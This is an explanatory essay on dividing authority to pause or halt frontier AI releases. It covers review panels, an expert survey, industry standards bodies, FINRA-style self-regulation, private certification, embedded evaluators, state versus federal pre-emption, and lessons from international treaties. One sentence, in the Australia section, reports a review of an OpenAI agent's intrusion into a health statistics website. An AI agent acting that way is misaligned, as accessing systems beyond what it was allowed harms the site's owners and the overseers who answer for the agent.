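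The benefit depends on what the reviewers learn during the pause. If they learn nothing, the lab catches only 84% of dangers and releases most of the others two weeks late. The engineer's pathogen result is a good candidate for a pause because two more weeks of tests could show whether it was a fault.

Such a rule also has to cover what happens when the pause runs out. A release that would make the weights public should stay on hold until the panel has voted, since nobody can reverse it. A service that hospitals already use might reasonably resume unless the panel extends the halt. The lab could require new evidence for a second pause, so that one reviewer can't block a model indefinitely.

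Majority votes work less well when reviewers have different expertise. If only one of the five understands biology, the other four may outvote the only person who can interpret the result. Only people who can assess the particular danger should therefore vote on a longer halt, even if this means bringing in outsiders.

### Too many vetoes

Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's advice that companies adopting AI set up at least seven committees or other oversight bodies. Each could presumably delay or block a project. If seven committees met monthly and reviewed a project one after another, the project would spend about three and a half months waiting for meetings. If each also blocked 10% of good projects, fewer than half of the good projects would pass all seven.

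The essay also warns that diffusion of responsibility could cancel out the advantage of a larger panel. If each reviewer is less careful because four colleagues will also look, and so notices only 20% of dangers, all five together catch 67%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer catches alone.

This argument is based on experience of ordinary companies, and according to the essay, deliberate friction can make sense in fields such as health care and finance. The argument is a good reason to limit how many people can order a long halt, but a weaker reason to limit how many can order a short one, provided that one named person must then organise the investigation. The experiments on AI agents also support this arrangement, because a named safety lead did better in them than making everyone responsible.

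### Who do experts hold responsible?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median rating for responsibility was usually 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to harm, but usually gave them only 2 or 3 for responsibility.

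The survey supports dividing power between labs and public bodies, because the experts did not think either could leave the problem to the other. But it does not show how to divide that power. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a developer might score highly for its skills and a regulator for its duty to the public. If both are "primarily responsible" for a danger but neither is assigned a specific decision, each may wait for the other to act.

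The experts gave relatively little responsibility to companies that provide computing power. They may have underrated these companies' ability to stop a model, since cloud companies can often switch off copies that the developer does not control.

### Comparing the proposals

Several proposals try to combine common rules with decisions by individual labs. The table compares them with a voluntary accord already in effect, which six companies signed at the White House in September.

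| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who decides on a release | Who outside the lab can stop it | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | The lab | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |
| Standards body planned by three labs | Outside testers, and perhaps the body itself | The lab | Nobody, on the reported plans | Accreditation for auditors, but no government oversight of the body |
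| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body | The lab, after required tests | The industry body, or a federal agency through the courts | The agency and the courts |
| Competing private bodies | The body the lab chooses | The lab | Nobody, but the lab can lose legal protection | The government |
| Evaluators inside labs | Outsiders with employees' access | The lab | Nobody | Not settled |

The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the September accord as four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor tests both, and independent directors make sure somebody fixes the faults. Each layer could catch mistakes in the one below, but the company chooses the people in all of them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies' deadlines cover hiring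 an auditor but not finishing an audit. A lab could therefore keep its promise and still release several models before its auditor reports.

#### The labs' own standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No established news outlet had reported its launch by early December.

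*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), the fullest account of the plan, reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what the labs must do to keep their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would share testing with CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources.

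SAFA could be useful even without power over releases. If five labs reported incidents in the same form, an auditor could notice that two of them had seen the same odd result. Accreditation would also make it harder for a lab to hire an incompetent auditor. But a lab that failed an audit could still release its model, unless the members agreed to give SAFA stop authority or a government made its standards compulsory.

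The choice of advisers could also weaken SAFA's independence. 李 lists Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, among possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would advise the body that accredits her own organisation, and Christiano would help set standards for a company his board controls. They would need to stay out of some decisions.

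Membership is another difficulty. The first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders will write rules that keep competitors out. A developer outside SAFA could also release a model similar to one that SAFA's members have held back.

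The three labs had first sought a framework with the government. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had in July proposed a standards body backed by the US government, comparing it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. As reported, SAFA is an industry body without government backing.

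#### Self-regulation under supervision

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Mark Thomas, 2026) describes FINRA, a private organisation with legal powers over brokerage firms, and proposes an equivalent for AI. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, and its more than 3,000 members pay fees that fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it from the business, and the firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to the courts. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

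Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and require the largest AI developers to join. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors. A model that scored above a set level on a biological test would need further tests before release. If a developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

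This is the only proposal in the table that gives an outside body stop authority. It also deals with two problems that have held back cooperation. A lab that followed the rules would not lose ground to a careless rival, because the rival would have to follow them too. Labs could also agree on safety rules with much less fear of an antitrust lawsuit, because Congress would have authorised the arrangement.

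However, self-policing in the finance industry has had serious failures. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' own association was supposed to police them. The SEC later required more public representatives on governing boards. FINRA also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, and afterwards set up an office for whistleblowers.

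Thomas expects a dozen AI companies to be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, but they would also be harder to discipline. If five labs funded the Forum equally, each would provide 20% of its budget, and the directors voting to suspend a model would include its maker's competitors. Some might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, while others might welcome a rival's delay. The plan therefore depends heavily on the independent directors and on an agency with enough expertise to overrule the Forum.

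A threshold on a standard test might also miss the engineer's result, since a few dangerous answers in several hundred runs could leave the overall score below the limit. The rules would need to let either a person or a score trigger further tests.

#### Competing private bodies

Dean Ball, who criticised the administration's licensing of models in June, had proposed a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise several private bodies, and each lab could choose one to certify that it met a high standard of care. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models.

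Ball wants several bodies so that they can try different standards and methods of checking. He also wants them to examine the whole company instead of approving one model at a time, because developers change their models almost weekly and some dangers arise before release. Examining the whole company is a sensible response to the break-ins of 2026, several of which involved unreleased models.

Labs might choose the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against this. In Thomas's account of private governance, the government can withdraw a body's authorisation after one member's safety failure. All its members then lose their legal protection, which gives them a reason to keep careless companies out. This works only if a body has enough members to watch one another and the government is willing to punish careful companies along with the careless one. A government might hesitate to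 remove legal protection from three of the country's largest AI developers.

The legal protection also has a disadvantage for the public, because a victim of misuse could lose the chance to sue a certified lab. Certification therefore benefits the public only if it prevents more harm than the threat of a lawsuit would have. California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, has a similar design, in which a state commission licenses the private bodies. Participation is again voluntary, so a lab that expected to fail could stay out.

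#### Evaluators with employees' access

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Weeks later, in October, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* still qualified its mention of such evaluators with "if they are appointed".

This access matters most before anyone has written a summary. An evaluator who could read the engineer's test runs and talk to her would not have to rely on her team's memo about "a few anomalous runs". But an evaluator who finds a danger still has to persuade the lab to act, and has little leverage if they need the lab's permission to speak publicly.

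Nuclear regulation gives a possible model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them after no more than seven years, partly so that they do not grow too close to the staff. They do not run the plant, but they report to an agency that can order it to shut down. An AI lab could similarly let evaluators order one short pause and send their evidence to a body that decides on a longer one. The evaluators would need protection from dismissal if they ordered a pause in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

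According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk proposed that rival labs test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skill, and because they would use their own tests, they would be less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes. But they also benefit when a competitor's release is delayed, and they could learn trade secrets from the testing. Their findings would therefore be better used to prompt neutral evaluators to re-examine a model than to veto its release.

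### States and the federal government

Stop authority can also be divided between levels of government. In the United States, Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. Anthropic included a pre-emption clause in an AI bill that it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws, let the federal government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and require no licence for evaluators. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

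Supporters of pre-emption argue that when state rules differ, the strictest state can end up deciding for the whole country. This is a reasonable worry about rules on how labs train models, because a lab cannot train the same model differently for each state. It is less convincing for orders to halt a service, because a company can usually tell which state a customer is in, so an order from California need not cut off users in Texas.

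Removing state laws would also remove a backup. California's incident reports and Illinois's mandatory audits produce information that federal agencies do not yet require. If Congress replaced them with a federal power that a court could approve only when catastrophe was imminent, fewer officials would learn of ambiguous results like the engineer's, and none could act on them. The country would then rely on a single federal reviewer, whose mistakes would apply everywhere.

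Thomas sees pre-emption as part of a bargain. Companies want one set of rules, safety advocates want enforceable ones, and neither side can get what it wants from Congress without the other. Giving up state laws could therefore be worthwhile if the federal rules were at least as strong.

Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further. The Clean Air Act has long allowed California to seek permission for stricter vehicle emission rules, which other states may copy. But in 2025 Congress cancelled three of these permissions, so a state's freedom to be stricter can depend on who controls the federal government. For AI, Congress might let states demand information and order short pauses, while reserving long national halts for a federal body. This would work like the two-stage rule for a panel of reviewers.

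Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia plans to separate expertise from enforcement at the national level, with its AI Safety Institute supplying technical advice and a new regulator imposing penalties. Labs would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The government announced the plan on 10 November, along with the findings of a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health statistics website. It has not yet published a draft law or said which companies the rules would cover.

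Britain's AI Security Institute has chosen a more limited role. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will help companies develop good practice but is not seeking to impose requirements. That may make labs more willing to share information with the institute, but someone else must act if they ignore its advice.

### Lessons from international regimes

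National rules apply only within a country's borders, so some people want an international body. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined how such bodies had worked in other fields.

Separate treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to address the conflict. By contrast, the World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might breach its rules. A central body can make countries act consistently, but its priorities can also displace others.

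Large agreements are also slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

An international body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew. A weak AI treaty might change little, but a strict one might lose the United States or China, the countries whose participation matters most.

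When there are several institutions, governments and companies can take an issue to whichever suits them. This "forum shopping" can help when one body is stuck. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and obtained a ban through a separate treaty. But a powerful country can use the same tactic to move an issue to a body with no power. Having several bodies also doesn't always protect against capture. A company has only one institution to influence when authority is centralised, but if there are ten smaller ones, a rich company can send representatives to every meeting, while a charity may be able to afford only one.

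Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggest that a central body might work if it covered a limited set of related issues and could change over time, for example by adding agreements in stages or letting old rules expire. They do not recommend a single structure. Their cases involve treaties between governments rather than rules for companies, in fields that mostly changed more slowly than AI, so they are better evidence about negotiation than about stopping a dangerous model. The cases do suggest starting with a step that requires little of reluctant countries, such as a common form for incident reports, while national regulators keep the power to order a halt.
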